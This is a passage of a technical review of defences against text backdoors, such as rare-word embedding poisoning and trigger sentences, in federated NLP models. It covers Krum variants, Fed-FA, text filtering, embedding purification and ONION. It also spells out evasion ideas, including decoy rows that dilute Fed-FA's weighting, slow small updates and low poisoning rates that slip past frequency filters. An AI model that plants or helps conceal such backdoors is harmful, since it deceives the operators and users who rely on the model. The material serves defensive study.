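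These tests provide little evidence about which components a server needs against rare embedding poisoning, because ordinary Krum already stopped that attack under the same conditions. They are more relevant to a server that must defend against several kinds of trigger.

Non-IID data, which most real federated systems have, weakened the defence considerably. Averaged over the four attacks, the attack success rate under Dim-Krum rose to 57.25%, compared with 69.61% under Krum and 92.00% under plain averaging, and Dim-Krum's clean accuracy fell to 78.29%. When clients' data differ, their honest updates differ widely too, and these differences can displace the backdoor from the selected 0.1%.

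Additional attackers had a similar effect, even with IID data:

| Malicious clients out of ten | Krum | Dim-Krum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.69% | 18.39% |
| 2 | 74.43% | 24.37% |
| 3 | 87.57% | 35.74% |
| 4 | 96.28% | 53.68% |

Zhang and colleagues do not break these figures down by attack, so the results for rare embedding poisoning alone could be better or worse.

The attack's success rate against Dim-Krum also varied around these averages, with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percentage points depending on which of the ten clients was malicious. The researchers explain that the rate is low when the server detects the malicious client and high when it doesn't. An operator who trains only one model therefore can't count on getting the average result.

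Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to make their updates resemble honest ones, either by leaving the trigger's embedding unchanged or by limiting the size of their changes. Attack success rates stayed between about 13% and 18%. They suggest that large changes are easy to detect and that the noise overwhelms small ones. These results are encouraging, but they cover only trigger words and not the trigger sentence, which was harder to stop from the outset.

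### A second set of tests

A year later, two of Dim-Krum's three designers and new colleagues tested the Krum family again in *Fed-FA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a rival defence. They used the same four datasets and ten clients, one of them malicious, but trained for 10 rounds instead of 30 and set Dim-Krum's noise at twice the clients' variation instead of five times. *Fed-FA* gives separate results for Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, which the 2022 study did not. The figures below are averages across two recurrent networks and a convolutional one, and the accuracy column comes from the runs with rare embedding poisoning.

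| Rule | Rare embedding poisoning | Rare word, data poisoning | Trigger sentence | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 97.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% | 86.2% |
| Krum | 21.7% | 96.2% | 98.0% | 79.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.6% | 83.9% | 91.6% | 85.5% |
| Bulyan | 12.1% | 67.2% | 93.4% | 85.7% |
| Dim-Krum | 14.1% | 34.0% | 48.4% | 84.5% |

Multi-Krum and Bulyan again reduced rare embedding poisoning to about the level expected without a backdoor. Multi-Krum has no second filter for individual values, so distances between whole updates were enough to expose the attack in these experiments. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say that changes confined to the trigger's embedding are obvious and easy to detect. This description fits an attacker who makes one large change and does not try to hide it. Neither study reports how Krum or Multi-Krum would perform against a rare-word attacker who keeps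 each change small and spreads it over many rounds.

Original Krum had a higher attack success rate and lost about 7 points of clean accuracy. Some of the difference in attack success may come from rounds in which the server picked the malicious update and applied it at full strength, and some from Krum's lower clean accuracy.

The 2022 paper gives one set of figures for the whole Krum family. Judging only from the numbers in the retest, those figures may be for Bulyan. With the convolutional network that both studies used, the four attacks had success rates of 11.03%, 52.36%, 98.41% and 41.16% against Bulyan in the retest, close to the 11.49%, 64.20%, 97.45% and 41.64% that the 2022 paper lists under Krum. Against Multi-Krum, the second attack's success rate was 96.41%, much further from the 2022 figure of 64.20%.

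It also casts doubt on the idea that a server has to discard clients to stop rare embedding poisoning. ResidualBase reduced the attack's success rate to about 13%, and the coordinate-wise median reduced it to 12.70%, compared with 80.73% in 2022. The rules were the same, so some other difference between the experiments must explain the change. The shorter training may have contributed.

Dim-Krum remained the best of the four Krum rules against the data-poisoning attacks, but it did clearly worse than in 2022. With two malicious clients, the attack success rate against Dim-Krum averaged 68.22% across all attacks and networks, compared with 24.37% in the first study. With three, it averaged 71.92%. The weaker noise explains part of this decline, since the trigger sentence already succeeded 42.80% of the time at that noise level in the earlier ablations.

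The ranking reversed on BERT, the only pretrained model in either study. On SST-2, a rare-word backdoor planted by data poisoning succeeded 12.93% of the time under Multi-Krum and 48.36% under Dim-Krum. For the trigger sentence, the rates were 37.38% and 46.03%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report no BERT result for rare embedding poisoning, so Yoo and Kwak's experiment with DistilBERT is still the main evidence that Multi-Krum stops that attack in a pretrained model.

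An attack can have a low success rate even when the server has not identified the attacker. In runs with up to four malicious clients, Zhang, Chen and colleagues counted how often the server discarded them based on Multi-Krum's distances. It caught 1.67% of them, whereas discarding clients at random would have caught about 40%. On average, malicious clients ranked 8.43rd out of ten for suspicion, so most honest clients looked more suspicious than they did. This result cannot come mainly from rare embedding poisoning by a single client, because Multi-Krum stopped that attack in the same study. For other text backdoors, and perhaps for several attackers acting together, whole-update distances can lead a server to discard honest clients and keep malicious ones.

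## Estimating how far a client's data departs from the others

Krum and Dim-Krum compare the clients' parameter changes, which can look ordinary even when a client is planting a text backdoor. The backdoor would be easier to see in the malicious client's training data, where, for example, every film review containing "cf" has the same label. Fed-FA, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed alongside their retest of the Krum family, tries to detect such data even though the server cannot read it. The server estimates from each update how far the client's data must depart from everyone else's, and discards the clients with the highest estimates.

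This reasoning fits data poisoning better than rare embedding poisoning, where the attacker can otherwise train normally. But the attacker normally finds the trigger's new embedding by training on examples that contain the trigger, so the update resembles one from a client whose data include such examples.

### Measuring the difference between two datasets

An f-divergence is a number that describes how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $p(z)$ is the probability of example $z$ in all the clients' data together and $q(z)$ is its probability in one client's data, then

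$$D_f(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z p(z)\, f\!\left(\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right)$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. If the client's data match the rest, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. Different choices of $f$ give different measures. The best known, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, uses $f(x) = x \log x$.

Suppose that ten clients hold equally large datasets, that 10% of the malicious client's examples contain the trigger, and that nobody else's do. The trigger then appears in 1% of the combined data. The malicious client's KL divergence is

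$$0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.01} + 0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.99} \approx 0.144$$

while an honest client's is log(1/0.99), or about 0.010. With access to the data, the server could easily tell them apart.

### From the data to the parameters

Fed-FA uses the curvature of the loss to estimate, from a client's update, how far its data depart from the other clients' data. It keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which gives one number $H_k$ for each parameter. Moving a parameter a small distance $\delta_k$ from its best value raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2} H_k \delta_k^2$. The higher $H_k$ is, the more the data must change to move that best value by a given amount, so the same parameter change is stronger evidence of unusual data where $H_k$ is high.

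Zhang, Chen and colleagues turn this into a formula in three steps. They write $r(z) = q(z)/p(z) - 1$ for the relative difference between the two distributions. If $r$ is small, the divergence is approximately $\frac{1}{2} f''(1)$ times the average of $r^2$. The difference in the data also moves the loss's minimum by an amount that depends on $r$ and the Hessian. Finally, they look for the smallest average of $r^2$ that could have produced the observed move. The result is

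$$D_f(q \,\|\, p) \gtrsim \frac{f''(1)}{2} \sum_k H_k \delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is the client's change to parameter $k$ minus the average change over all clients. The sum is the f-divergence indicator. The factor in front is the same for every client, so the choice of $f$ does not affect the ranking. It does have to be smooth at 1, which rules out total variation, a common f-divergence that Xie and colleagues list beside KL in their proofs for CRFL.

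Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 0.0001 and 0.000001. Client A differs from the average by 0.1 on the first parameter only, and client B by 0.1 on the second only. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average, but A's indicator is 0.0001 × 0.1² = 0.000001, while B's is 0.00000001, a hundred times smaller. B would have to differ from the average by 1.0 on the second parameter to look as suspicious as A.

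These curvatures are the rough averages that Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured. The higher one comes from outside the embedding layer and the lower one from inside it. So the indicator, used on its own, gives far less weight to the embedding layer, which is the layer a rare-word attacker changes.

The formula gives a lower bound, so a client with a low value may still have data that diverges far more from the others. The small-$r$ approximation is also poor for backdoors. In the example above, $r$ is 9 for texts with the trigger, and the approximation puts the malicious client's divergence at 0.41 instead of 0.144. This error matters less for ranking clients than for measuring their divergence. When the researchers mixed datasets in known proportions, the square root of the indicator had a correlation above 0.98 with the square root of the true divergence, compared with just over 0.90 for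 straight-line distance.

### Estimating curvature without client data

The server needs a curvature value for every parameter but has no client data from which to calculate it. It takes a few unlabelled texts, four for each class, gives them random labels, and runs them through the current global model. For each parameter it averages the squared gradient:

$$\hat{H}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k}\right)^2\right]$$

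This is an estimate of Fisher information, which equals the curvature under standard assumptions. *Parameter Disparities Dissection for Backdoor Defense in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a measure of how much the model's output changes when a parameter changes slightly.

Random labels are enough for this estimate because the server only needs to identify which parameters have more curvature than others. Multiplying every value by the same factor would not change the ranking of clients. Correctly labelled texts did no better in the tests, where the average attack success rate was 20.06% with them and 19.51% with random labels.

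### Giving rare words a usable weight

A collection of texts this small misses nearly all rare words. A two-label sentiment task needs eight texts, and the experiments cut texts off at 200 words, so the eight texts contain at most 1,600 of the 25,000 words in the vocabulary. At least 93% of the embedding rows therefore have zero gradient and zero estimated curvature. Since the indicator multiplies each squared change by the curvature, an attacker could put any values in those rows without raising the score.

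Fed-FA closes this gap by redistributing curvature within the embedding layer. For each embedding parameter $k$, the server computes

$$s_k = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |u_k^i| + \epsilon\right)^2, \qquad \hat{H}_k \leftarrow \frac{\sum_{j \in E} \hat{H}_j}{\sum_{j \in E} s_j}\; s_k$$

where $u_k^i$ is client $i$'s change to the parameter, $E$ is the set of all embedding parameters and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, $10^{-8}$. The layer's total curvature stays the same, but each parameter's share now depends on how much the clients changed it.

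Suppose the attacker changes one parameter in the trigger's row by 0.8 and the nine honest clients leave it alone. The average absolute change is 0.08, so $s_k$ is 0.0064. For a parameter in a common word's row that every client changes by 0.01, $s_k$ is 0.0001. The trigger's parameter, which had no weight before, now has 64 times the weight of the common word's, and the attacker's value for it is also the furthest from the average.

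The justification comes from diffusion theory, which treats training as a random walk. Where curvature is small, the typical size of a parameter's change should be proportional to the square root of its curvature. With ten clients, the theorem's formula guarantees this proportionality only to within about 76%, with a probability of 90%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues reassign curvature only in the embedding layer because they measured a correlation of 0.47 between the two quantities there, compared with 0.02 in the other layers.

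An attacker's deliberate change is not a random walk, so the theorem does not cover the trigger's row. The rule works on that row only when the change is large enough to raise the row's weight, which a single client's change can do. If the attacker moves the number by only 0.01, $s_k$ falls to 0.000001, a hundredth of the common word's value. While the trigger's row is a small part of the layer's total, its contribution to the attacker's score grows with the fourth power of the change, so a change one tenth as large adds a ten-thousandth as much. An attacker who moves the row slowly over many rounds might therefore escape notice, though nobody has tested this.

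The researchers removed or altered each component in turn. The figures are averages over all four attacks, four datasets and three networks.

| Version | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full Fed-FA | 19.51% | 85.70% |
| No reassignment | 39.78% | 85.79% |
| Reassignment across the whole model | 42.03% | 85.34% |
| Reassignment within every layer separately | 52.75% | 85.41% |
| Reversed reassignment (less weight for larger changes) | 82.27% | 84.44% |
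| Straight-line distance instead of the indicator | 58.50% | 84.78% |

Removing the reassignment doubles the average success rate. Judging by the mechanism, rare embedding poisoning should benefit most from the removal, but there are no separate figures for that attack. The average over four attacks is 39.78%, so the success rate of any one of them could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

### Results against the rare-word attack

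In each round, the server averages the updates from the six of ten clients with the lowest indicators. The main tests were from the retest and used IID data. These are the success rates of rare embedding poisoning on each network, averaged over the four datasets. GRU and LSTM are the recurrent networks.

| Rule | GRU | LSTM | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 96.82% | 99.32% | 96.80% |
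| Coordinate-wise median | 11.44% | 14.90% | 11.76% |
| Krum | 21.55% | 23.67% | 19.97% |
| Multi-Krum | 11.07% | 15.03% | 11.72% |
| Bulyan | 11.35% | 13.88% | 11.03% |
| Dim-Krum | 13.61% | 15.06% | 13.60% |
| Fed-FA | 10.99% | 13.90% | 11.49% |

Fed-FA and most of the alternatives stop the attack. Fed-FA's average of 12.13% is no better than Bulyan's, and the averages vary by one or two points between random seeds. For an operator worried only about this attack, these results give no reason to prefer Fed-FA to Multi-Krum or the median.

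Zhang, Chen and colleagues built the vocabulary from the most frequent words in the data, and the median still worked. This weakens one possible explanation for the median's failure in the 2022 tests, that honest clients' texts contained the triggers, unless the longer training in 2022 made the difference.

Fed-FA's advantage over Dim-Krum appears when the attacker switches to data poisoning. Under Fed-FA, a rare-word trigger learned this way succeeded 15.40% of the time, less than half its rate under Dim-Krum. The trigger sentence succeeded 28.30% of the time, also well below its rate under Dim-Krum, and the sentence-structure trigger 22.21%, compared with 29.71% under Dim-Krum. On the convolutional network, however, Dim-Krum did slightly better against the rare-word and sentence-structure triggers. SST-2 was again the hardest dataset to defend, with an average attack success rate of 31.94%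 under Fed-FA, and AgNews was the easiest, with 3.43%.

With no attacker present, Fed-FA reduced clean accuracy only slightly, from 86.13% with plain averaging to 85.73%. Dim-Krum reduced it to 84.53%.

In the detection test where Multi-Krum missed almost every malicious client, Fed-FA caught 66.67% of them. It also discarded 32.26% of the honest clients, largely because it always discards four clients out of ten. A version that discards only clients above a threshold discarded 10.16% of the honest clients but caught just 30% of the malicious ones.

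On BERT, the two data-poisoning attacks tested again succeeded least often against Fed-FA, at 9.11% for the rare word and 27.10% for the trigger sentence. Their success rates against Multi-Krum were about 4 and 10 points higher. It is unknown how well Fed-FA defends a pretrained model against rare embedding poisoning.

### When honest clients differ

Fed-FA measures unusual data, and with non-IID clients unusual data is normal. Consider an honest client on a two-label task, 90% of whose reviews are positive, while the combined data are evenly split. Its KL divergence is

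$$0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

or about two and a half times that of the malicious client in the earlier example. Better curvature estimates would not help, because the honest client's data really are further from the rest.

When client data was made non-IID with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, Fed-FA's average attack success rate rose from 19.51% to 52.41%, and its clean accuracy fell to 79.48%, about 4 points below plain averaging. Dim-Krum did worse, with an attack success rate of 66.63% and clean accuracy of 77.67%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and attribute it to the assumption that client data is IID, which they say existing robust rules share.

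Adding malicious clients also weakens the defence, even with IID data. The average attack success rate was 36.18% with two and 49.62% with three. Both rates are well below Dim-Krum's, but still high enough to be useful to an attacker. Neither set of figures includes a separate result for rare embedding poisoning.

Later work treats the rejection of honest clients as a central problem. *FedSurrogate* (2026) attributes the high false-positive rates of existing detection methods to non-IID data. It replaces only the suspicious layers of a flagged client's update with those of a similar, more trusted client, so that wrongly flagging an honest client does less harm.

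Huang and colleagues also weight changes by Fisher information, but each client calculates the weights on its own data. This avoids the shortage of rare words in the server's data, and they designed the method for non-IID clients. However, they tested it only on images. A malicious client could also report a weight of zero for the trigger's row. The server would then ignore that row when comparing clients, but if it kept the client, it would still apply the change to that row at full strength.

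### Attackers who know about the defence

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested attackers who add a penalty to their training loss to keep their parameters close to the global model. One version penalised all changes equally, and the other targeted Fed-FA by weighting changes by the attacker's own estimate of curvature. Fed-FA still detected attackers who used a weak penalty, while a strong penalty made their updates too small to plant a backdoor even under plain averaging. At intermediate settings, the first version slightly evaded detection by a server that used straight-line distance, but not by Fed-FA. A separate attack that divided the backdoor among several clients succeeded 13.45% of the time against Fed-FA, compared with 100% under plain averaging.

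None of these attackers exploited the reassignment rule, which depends on the clients' own updates. Because the embedding layer's total curvature is fixed, a malicious client could shift most of it to an unrelated rare row by making a very large change there. The server would discard this client, but a second malicious client's smaller change to the trigger's row would then lose most of its weight. Suppose ordinary changes average 0.001 across 7.5 million embedding parameters and the first client changes 300 of them by 8. The weight on every other row falls by a factor of about 27. This figure is only calculated from the formula, but the researchers do suggest protecting the estimates from attackers' interference as future work.

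### What the convergence theorem requires

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove that Fed-FA is Byzantine-resilient, meaning that malicious clients can pull the expected result only a limited distance from the average honest update $g$:

$$\lVert \mathbb{E}[\text{result}] - g \rVert \le \frac{m}{\lceil (n+1)/2 \rceil}\sqrt{\frac{\eta L}{\mu}}\; \lVert g \rVert$$

Here $m$ is the number of malicious clients out of $n$, and $L$ and $\mu$ are the highest and lowest curvatures near the best parameters. On each parameter, the variance of honest clients' changes must be at most $\eta$ times the square of the average change. The factor in front of $\lVert g \rVert$ must be below 1. The proof also assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious, that all honest clients have the same expected update, and that the curvature estimates are accurate.

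Text clients are unlikely to meet these conditions. Using the measured averages as a guide, $L/\mu$ is at least about 100, so with one attacker among ten clients, $\eta$ must be below 0.36. But if only one honest client in ten uses a word and changes its row, the variance is 9 times the squared average, which is 25 times the limit. If nobody uses a word, the curvature on its row is zero, so $\mu$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

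Even when the theorem's conditions hold, a backdoor confined to one row of the embedding matrix can stay within its limit, as it can within Krum's. The evidence that Fed-FA stops backdoors therefore comes from the experiments.

### Cost and outside assessment

In the experiments, Fed-FA spent less than a tenth of its total aggregation time estimating the curvature. The server compares each client with the average instead of comparing every pair. It also needs no record of earlier rounds, so Fed-FA is better suited than Dim-Krum to systems where clients seldom return. The server still needs access to every client's individual update.

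The survey *Federated Large Language Models*, which did not test Fed-FA, criticises it for the complexity of calculating the Hessian and the f-divergence, and for its limited protection with non-IID data. The Fed-FA paper's own results support the criticism about non-IID data. The complexity criticism is weaker because Fed-FA never computes the full Hessian, which would have about 56 trillion entries for 7.5 million parameters. It uses a handful of gradient calculations instead, which should be practical even for much larger models.

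No one appears to have published an independent replication of Fed-FA, so the evidence for it comes from its designers' own experiments. Every client took part in every round of the main tests, but Dao and colleagues found that recent defences can fail in hidden ways when client participation is realistic.

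## Filtering text and repairing embeddings

Median aggregation, Krum and Fed-FA all work on the clients' updates. Other defences look for a rare-word backdoor elsewhere. A client can filter its text before training, the server can repair the finished embedding matrix, and whoever runs the deployed model can check each input as it arrives.

### Filtering a client's text before training

In January 2026 the journal *Electronics* published a filter that each client runs on its own text. Chen and Li (2026), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, built it from three stages. In the readability stage, the client scores every text with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which gives lower scores to long sentences and long words:

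$$\text{FRE} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

The client discards texts that score more than two standard deviations below the mean. In the frequency stage, it sets aside about 150 very common words, counts the rest, and flags any word whose count is far above the average. It alters each text containing a flagged word with 60% probability, usually by swapping the word for a synonym and otherwise by inserting or deleting words at random. In the sequence stage, it counts runs of consecutive words in the same way and discards the texts with the most unusually frequent runs, up to 10% of its data.

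Looking for frequent words can reveal a rare trigger word because the model learns the trigger from poisoned examples that contain it. The trigger therefore has to appear far more often in the malicious client's data than in ordinary text. Suppose a client has 700 sentences of 20 words each, and "cf" normally occurs once in a million words. An honest client's data would contain it 0.014 times on average. If the attacker inserts it into 10% of the sentences, it occurs 70 times, which is 5,000 times the expected number.

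Chen and Li tested the filter with ten clients, four of which took part in each round. The table gives the success rates of the rare-word attack they call BadNet, which inserts words such as "cf" at random positions. Sentiment140 consists of tweets, and Yelp consists of business reviews.

| Stages used | SST-2 | Sentiment140 | Amazon reviews | Yelp | AgNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90–100% | 94–100% | 91.0% | 98.6% | 95–97% |
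| Readability | 68.4% | 74.9% | 8.5% | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| Frequency | 11.6% | 71.1% | 8.7% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Sequences | 10.2% | 44.2% | 6.3% | 98.1% | 7.8% |
| Readability and frequency | 46.9% | 78.6% | 13.1% | 4.0% | 24.7% |
| Readability and sequences | 15.8% | 34.2% | 9.1% | 11.0% | 12.1% |
| Frequency and sequences | 11.4% | 27.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% | 10.7% |
| All three | 8.9% | 26.0% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 10.0% |

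With all three stages, the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time on every dataset except the tweets, and clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

The readability and frequency stages together defended less well than either alone on Sentiment140, the Amazon reviews and AgNews. On SST-2, the attack succeeded 46.9% of the time against both stages, compared with 11.6% against the frequency stage alone. One possible reason is that the readability stage removes some of the poisoned texts, which lowers the trigger's count until the frequency stage no longer flags it. Chance may also play a part, since the attack's success rate without a defence varied by ten percentage points between experiments on SST-2.

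Some of the good results are hard to explain from how the defence works. A ten-word sentence with 15 syllables has a readability score of 69.8. Inserting "cf" raises the score to 72.6 if the software counts it as one syllable, so the poisoned sentence scores as easier to read. A single word inserted at random positions should not produce repeated sequences either, because its neighbours differ each time. That fits the sequence stage failing on Yelp, but not its success on the other four datasets. The figures need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

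The more basic limit is the kind of attacker the filter can stop. Chen and Li assume that a malicious client adds poisoned text to its data, then runs the filter and trains as usual. This is realistic when the client's software is trustworthy but its text is not, as with a shop that trains on reviews written by strangers. In rare embedding poisoning, the attacker controls the client's training, so it can skip the filter, or run it, train normally on the cleaned text and change the trigger's embedding afterwards.

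### Finding triggers by how far their embeddings move

*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) looks for triggers in the embedding matrix instead of the text. It assumes the defender is training a model centrally on a dataset that may contain poisoned examples. The defender first trains only the embedding layer. A backdoor is easier to learn than the main task, so the trigger's row moves further than most. On SST-2, with a rare-word trigger in 10% of the examples, the trigger's row moved almost 0.1 further than ordinary rows. When the whole network was trained, the difference was only about 0.01.

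For each token $t$ (a word or word fragment in the vocabulary), the defender measures the distance between its embedding before training, $\varepsilon(t)$, and after it, $\varepsilon'(t)$:

$$s(t) = \lVert \varepsilon'(t) - \varepsilon(t) \rVert$$

and flags the tokens that moved furthest. It does this once with the full network and once with only the embedding layer and the final classifier. It then deletes the tokens flagged in that smaller network from the data and repeats the search, to expose more complex triggers. The fraction flagged each time, $\alpha$, is 0.05. The paper defines $\alpha$ as a number between 0 and 1 but also writes it as a percentage, so this could mean 1,526 of BERT's 30,522 tokens or only 15.

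To neutralise a flagged token, the defender overwrites the coordinates of its row that changed most:

$$\varepsilon^c_i(t) = \begin{cases} \varepsilon'_i(t) & \text{if } |\varepsilon'_i(t) - \varepsilon_i(t)| < \bar d \\ \varepsilon'_i(p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the padding token, a meaningless filler that makes texts equally long, and $\bar d$ is the average distance moved by all the rows. The defender keeps the other coordinates to preserve what the model has learned about harmless words flagged by mistake. As written, the rule compares one coordinate's change with the movement of a whole row. If a change is spread evenly over 768 coordinates, the row has to move about 28 times the average distance before the defender overwrites anything. Finally, the defender trains the model briefly on clean data.

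On BERT, this repair reduced the success rate of a rare-word trigger learned by data poisoning from 100% to 5.97% on SST-2, 4.04% on OLID (a collection of tweets labelled for offensive language) and 0.83% on AgNews. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.7 points. When only 0.7% of the SST-2 examples contained a trigger sentence, the repair reduced the backdoor's success rate from 92.37% to 7.36%.

The 0.7% test also suggests a way around Chen and Li's frequency stage. In the earlier example of a client with 700 sentences, poisoning 0.7% of them means about five sentences, too few to make the trigger stand out as a frequent word. However, averaging with honest clients would weaken such a backdoor, and Jiang and colleagues did not test federated training.

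The same study also compared replacement values. Against the trigger sentence, putting the padding token's embedding in the flagged rows lowered the success rate to 4.91%, but restoring the original pretrained embeddings left it at 99.88%. This is probably because data poisoning had trained the rest of the network to respond to the sentence, and restoring the original embeddings of its ordinary words preserved that response. Against rare embedding poisoning, restoring the trigger's row should remove the backdoor completely, because the attacker changed only that row.

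### Comparing each change with the word's frequency

Embedding purification restores rows in this way, but it needs no poisoned training data to find them. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, designed it for someone who has downloaded a model trained for a particular task and suspects it has a backdoor, but who can also download the clean pretrained model it was made from, such as BERT.

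Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between word $i$'s embeddings in the two models and $f_i$ the word's count in a large collection of ordinary text. The defender ranks words by

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \delta_i \rVert}{\log \max(f_i, 20)}$$

and resets the 200 highest-ranked rows to their pretrained values. The logarithm comes from treating training as a random walk, in which the distance travelled grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. A word's row takes a step only when the word occurs, so a common word's row should move further than a rare one's. By this formula, the row of a word that occurs a million times can move 4.6 times as far as the row of a word that occurs 20 times before it looks equally suspicious. In an SST-2 model, the trigger's value was 0.4353 and every other word's was below 0.1.

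Zhang, Lyu and colleagues combine this step with fine-mixing, which resets a random selection of the remaining parameters to their pretrained values and then trains the model on a few clean examples, usually 64. They tested the combination against the single-row attack that rare embedding poisoning is adapted from. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question.

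| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% | 14.25% | 92.55% | 89.56% |
| IMDB | 100% | 7.30% | 93.12% | 91.30% |
| Amazon | 100% | 5.90% | 95.48% | 93.15% |
| QQP | 99.98% | 15.40% | 91.38% | 82.32% |
| QNLI | 96.23% | 29.52% | 91.56% | 82.83% |

Training on the clean examples alone left the attack's success rate at essentially 100% on the three sentiment tasks, because such a small set of examples rarely contains the trigger.

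Most of the lost accuracy probably comes from the mixing. The researchers chose how many parameters to reset in that step by allowing accuracy to fall to a set limit, whereas purification resets 200 rows, which affects few texts. Purification also seems to provide much of the protection against this attack. When the researchers added it to fine-pruning, a method that sets some parameters to zero before retraining, the average success rate of seven attacks on SST-2 fell from 100% to 62.03%. If the whole improvement came from the three attacks that edit the trigger's embedding directly, their average success rate fell to about 11%.

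An attacker who knows about purification can penalise changes to the trigger's embedding during training, which pushes the backdoor into the rest of the network. Combining purification with fine-mixing still reduced this attack's success rate to 21.85% on SST-2 and 32.48% on QNLI, mainly because of the mixing. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023) introduced fine-purifying, a stronger alternative to fine-mixing. Across four datasets, two models and two backdoor attacks, the average attack success rate was 23.60% after fine-purifying, compared with 36.48% after fine-mixing.

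### Resetting rows in a federated model

Both repair methods were built for centralised training, and a federated server can use only parts of them. It cannot search for triggers as Jiang and colleagues do, because that requires the poisoned text. Embedding purification needs only two embedding matrices and a list of word frequencies. The server has the matrix it started from, $E^0$, and the current aggregated one, $E^t$, so it can calculate

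$$r_w = \frac{\lVert E^t_w - E^0_w \rVert}{\log \max(f_w, 20)}$$

for every word $w$. No published experiment appears to have tried this on a federated model, so what follows is reasoning and arithmetic.

Suppose that after 50 rounds the rows of both "cf" and "film" have moved by 0.7. If "film" occurs a million times in the frequency list and "cf" fewer than 20 times, the adjusted value is 0.05 for "film" and 0.23 for "cf". The adjusted value therefore separates the two words even though their rows moved the same distance. The signal may be clearer in federated training than in centralised training, because the attacker causes nearly all the movement in the trigger's row.

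The comparison also catches slow attacks. An attacker can keep the change in each update small enough to look normal, but the changes must add up to a large one for the backdoor to work in the final model. The comparison takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model. If the server trains a model from scratch, it can use each row's random initial values as $E^0$, since a row that no honest client uses should still be close to them.

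If the server resets rows during training, it also has to clear their stored momentum. In the earlier momentum example, if the server resets the coordinate right after the attacker's round but keeps the velocity, the coordinate still moves by 0.72 over the following rounds, 90% of what the attacker wanted. A reset after the last round avoids this and leaves the attacker no chance to poison the row again.

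Resetting a fixed number of rows would be a mistake. An attacker could make larger changes to 200 other unused words, pushing the trigger down to 201st place without reducing clean accuracy. The server can prevent this by resetting every row above a threshold, such as the 0.1 that separated the trigger from other words in the SST-2 model. Changing these decoy words also makes the attack easier to stop by clipping. An update that changes 201 rows equally is about 14 times as long as one that changes a single row by the same amount, so if the server clips it to a length of 0.5, each row moves by at most 0.035 before averaging.

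Like the median, resetting rows harms honest clients with unusual vocabularies. The row for a new drug's name could exceed the threshold, and resetting it would erase what the model had learned about the word from hospitals. The server can reduce this damage by inserting each flagged word into validation sentences and resetting only the words that act as triggers.

An attacker who expects these repairs could switch to data poisoning. Restoring the original rows might then achieve little, as the 99.88% result for the trigger sentence shows.

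### Removing unlikely words from each input

Whoever runs the finished model can leave the backdoor in place and try to keep the trigger from reaching it. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed a defence that looks for words that do not fit their sentence. It uses a separate language model, GPT-2, to calculate a text's perplexity, which is higher when the model finds the text less probable. *MSDT* (2022) gives the score for the $i$-th word as

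$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the full text and $p_i$ its perplexity without that word. Suppose "the film was cf wonderful" has a perplexity of 400. Without "cf" it might fall to 60, which gives "cf" a score of 340. Without "wonderful" it might fall only to 380, for a score of 20. The defence deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

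The threshold determines how much ordinary text the defence deletes. *MSDT* gives its range as −100 to 0. At −100, the defence deletes a word even if removing it makes the text less probable, as long as the perplexity rises by less than 100. This removes more triggers, but also more of the words the classifier needs. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) instead uses the same perplexity changes to decide whether a whole input is poisoned.

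ONION depends only on the text, so its deletion step works the same way whether the attacker planted the backdoor by editing an embedding or by poisoning data. Its success does depend on whether the trigger looks out of place. In the news recommender that Yoo and Kwak describe, the attacker writes the article and could use an invented surname as the trigger, placed where a surname belongs. Deleting every unfamiliar surname would damage many legitimate articles.

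### Testing each input with a second rare word

*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) turns the single-row attack into a defence. The defender picks its own rare word and trains only that word's embedding, so that inserting the word makes the model somewhat less confident on clean texts. If a text contains the attacker's trigger, the backdoor should keep the model's confidence steady when the defender's word is inserted, so a small drop is a sign of an attack.

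The defender protects one label at a time, for instance "positive" in a review classifier. Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability for that label on text $x$, and let $\Delta(x) = p(x) - p(x + \hat t)$ be the drop after inserting the defender's word $\hat t$. Using clean texts with that label, the defender trains the embedding to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda \max(0,\ c_{\text{low}} - \Delta(x)) + \max(0,\ \Delta(x) - c_{\text{up}})\right]$$

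with $\lambda = 1$, $c_{\text{low}} = 0.1$ and $c_{\text{up}} = 0.3$. The loss is zero when the drop lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The upper limit matters because a stronger word might overpower the attacker's trigger too, and then poisoned and clean texts would look alike.

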